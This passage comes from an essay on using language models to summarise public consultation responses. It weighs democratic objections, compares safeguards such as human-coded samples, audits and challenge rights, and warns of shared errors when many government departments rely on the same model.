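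A consultation could have all of these problems. Suppose an organizer publishes 400 pages of prompts and logs a week after the minister's decision. The consultation is then open in a sense, but a tenants' group with one part-time employee gains very little. Ananny and Crawford proposed looking at the people, institutions and software together, and asking who can hold whom to account. For an organizer, naming the official who can order a recount may therefore be as important as naming the model.

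Their argument is weaker against disclosures about results. Blind test scores and counts of lost submissions don't require anyone to see inside the model. An organizer with little time should publish these before explaining how the model works.

In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (2024), the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali consider proposals to have models summarize citizens' views, combine them, or predict what people would choose. They argue that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, and that automating them loses that value even if the results are accurate. They also worry that models could displace the fair and open procedures that people need when their interests conflict. They would keep models well away from formal democratic decisions, but see a use for them in informal public debate, for example in helping people find information.

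On this view, a perfect summary can still be a poor substitute for listening. A woman who writes to a minister about her benefits wants someone with power to take in what she wrote, not just record it correctly. If a model relays her point accurately but no official reads her letter, disclosure only confirms that she didn't get the attention she wanted.

The reply to Lazar and Manuali's objection is that ministers never read 50,000 letters. Before language models, junior staff or contractors sorted the letters and the minister saw a summary. The model's speed could also leave officials more time to read the letters themselves, but the reply is good only if they spend that time reading. A consultation also falls between informal debate and a formal decision, because it informs the decision without binding anyone. The objection is strongest where officials have a duty to consider what people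 wrote, a duty that DSIT listed as an unresolved legal concern for Consult.

### What organizers could add

If disclosure alone leaves the errors in place, an organizer also needs a way to find or prevent them. The table lists the main options, with rough figures that assume a consultation with 20,000 responses unless stated otherwise.

| Measure | Cost | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
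| Second provider's model | Perhaps a few hundred pounds, plus staff time | Shows which findings depend on the model | Both models may make the same mistake |
| Human-coded sample | About seven hours per coder for 400 responses | Measures missed and wrong labels | Misses rare points, and people have biases too |
| Open-weight model | Suitable computers and staff who can run them | Outsiders can run the same model years later | May be just as biased |
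| Participants approve the summary | Small in an assembly; another round of emails in a consultation | Catches statements that people reject | Each person can judge only her own view |
| Right to challenge | About 50 staff hours if 1% of respondents use it and each case takes 15 minutes | Corrects errors that only the respondent would notice | Favors confident and organized people |
| Independent audit | Fees, and staff time to give access | Can inspect logs and trade secrets | The auditor may want more work from the organizer |
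| No model for some tasks | Up to £100,000 to analyze a whole consultation by hand | Removes the provider's influence on those tasks | People also miss points and soften language |

A human-coded sample is the best value for most consultations. It produces the figures a minister needs to correct a count, and it works even when the model is closed and the vendor won't cooperate. The second model is so cheap that there is little reason to leave it out, but it can't replace the human coders.

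Open-weight models protect the organizer from sudden changes and from a vendor's bargaining power, which Bryson warned about in Stokel-Walker's article. But rerunning a biased model gives the same biased result.

Having participants approve the summary suits an assembly, where 50 people can read and change a draft in an afternoon. The organizer should let a minority attach its own statement, since a vote on the summary could otherwise remove the minority's view a second time. In a consultation, the people who reply to a draft are likely to be those with the most time.

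A right to challenge needs more careful design than it usually gets. Each respondent could receive a link showing the themes the model assigned to their answers, with two weeks to dispute them, and a person would decide each case. Correcting one label among 20,000 changes almost nothing, so the benefit comes from finding repeated errors. If 30 people complain that the model filed their point about buses under "jobs", staff should search every response in that theme and recode the ones about buses. The two weeks must end before officials make the decision they are consulting on. A campaign could submit a large number of complaints, so staff should count the distinct arguments as well as the complaints.

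Auditors are useful where the public can't see the evidence, such as a vendor's system prompt. But they have their own conflicts of interest. Loewenstein and colleagues note that the accounting firms that audited Enron and WorldCom also sold them consulting services, and that credit-rating agencies depended on the firms whose bonds they rated. A company that audits a department's consultations and hopes to be rehired has a similar conflict. A parliament or a national audit office should choose and pay the auditor, at least for the most important decisions.

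Some tasks are better done without a model. One is helping people write their answers on the consultation form, because the warnings in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment did not reduce the influence. People with dyslexia or poor English may need help, and a human helper or a tool that only corrects spelling would be safer. Another is approving the final list of themes, since a point left out at that stage can't be recovered. Small consultations often don't need a model, because 300 responses of 40 words each take less than an hour to read.

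For major decisions about people's rights or income, officials should also read a large random sample of the original responses and report how many they read. This partly answers Lazar and Manuali's objection, which testing cannot do. It won't satisfy people who believe a human should read every response, and their case is reasonable when there are 2,000 responses rather than 100,000.

### Many organizers, few providers

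A further problem arises when many organizers use the same model, because they can all make the same error. Suppose ten departments each have a 20% chance of missing complaints from rural areas. If their errors are independent, about two of the ten will miss the complaints, and the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and make the same error, that chance rises to 20%. Each department's risk is unchanged, but the government as a whole could go for years without hearing the complaints, and comparing the departments' reports would not reveal the omission.

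Human analysts aren't fully independent either, since many went to the same universities and work in the same city. But the UK government plans to offer Consult to every central department. AlgorithmWatch also notes that the Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini and that the Ministry of Justice has a deal with OpenAI to give ChatGPT to 2,500 civil servants. It warns that apparent agreement among officials may come from similar prompts to the same chatbots.

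Using several providers helps less than might be expected. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 212 political issues with 3,916 realistic requests for writing, such as essays and articles, to make about 2.5 million prompts. On a subset of 20 issues, all the tested models were closer to the views of US Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. Those models are now old, and writing an essay is a different task from sorting someone else's. Still, this result and the New York experiment, in which two models agreed with each other more than with people, suggest that different providers' models share some tendencies.

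The same few models can also act at several points in one consultation. A resident may ask ChatGPT to help with her objection, a related model may sort it, and another may help an adviser brief the minister. An AI tool for objecting to planning applications already exists in the UK, according to Chris Schmitz, a researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a biased model could sway a whole population if enough people wrote with it. Even a perfect analysis of the submissions would then report a view that the model had helped to create. An organizer could compare the responses with a survey that gives no writing help, though people could still use a chatbot at home.

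Sharing one tool also has advantages. It can be tested better than ten improvised ones, and a correction reaches every department at once. But someone has to find the error first, and a disclosure for a single consultation won't reveal it. A government would need a public list of which model handled which consultation, and a team that reviews the consultations together.

That team could take one consultation in ten each year and have people code 400 responses from each without seeing the model's labels. For the UK's 600 or so consultations, this would take one set of coders about 400 hours. If the model had undercounted complaints about transport or rural services in most of the 60 samples, the team would have found a pattern of error that no single department could have recognized.
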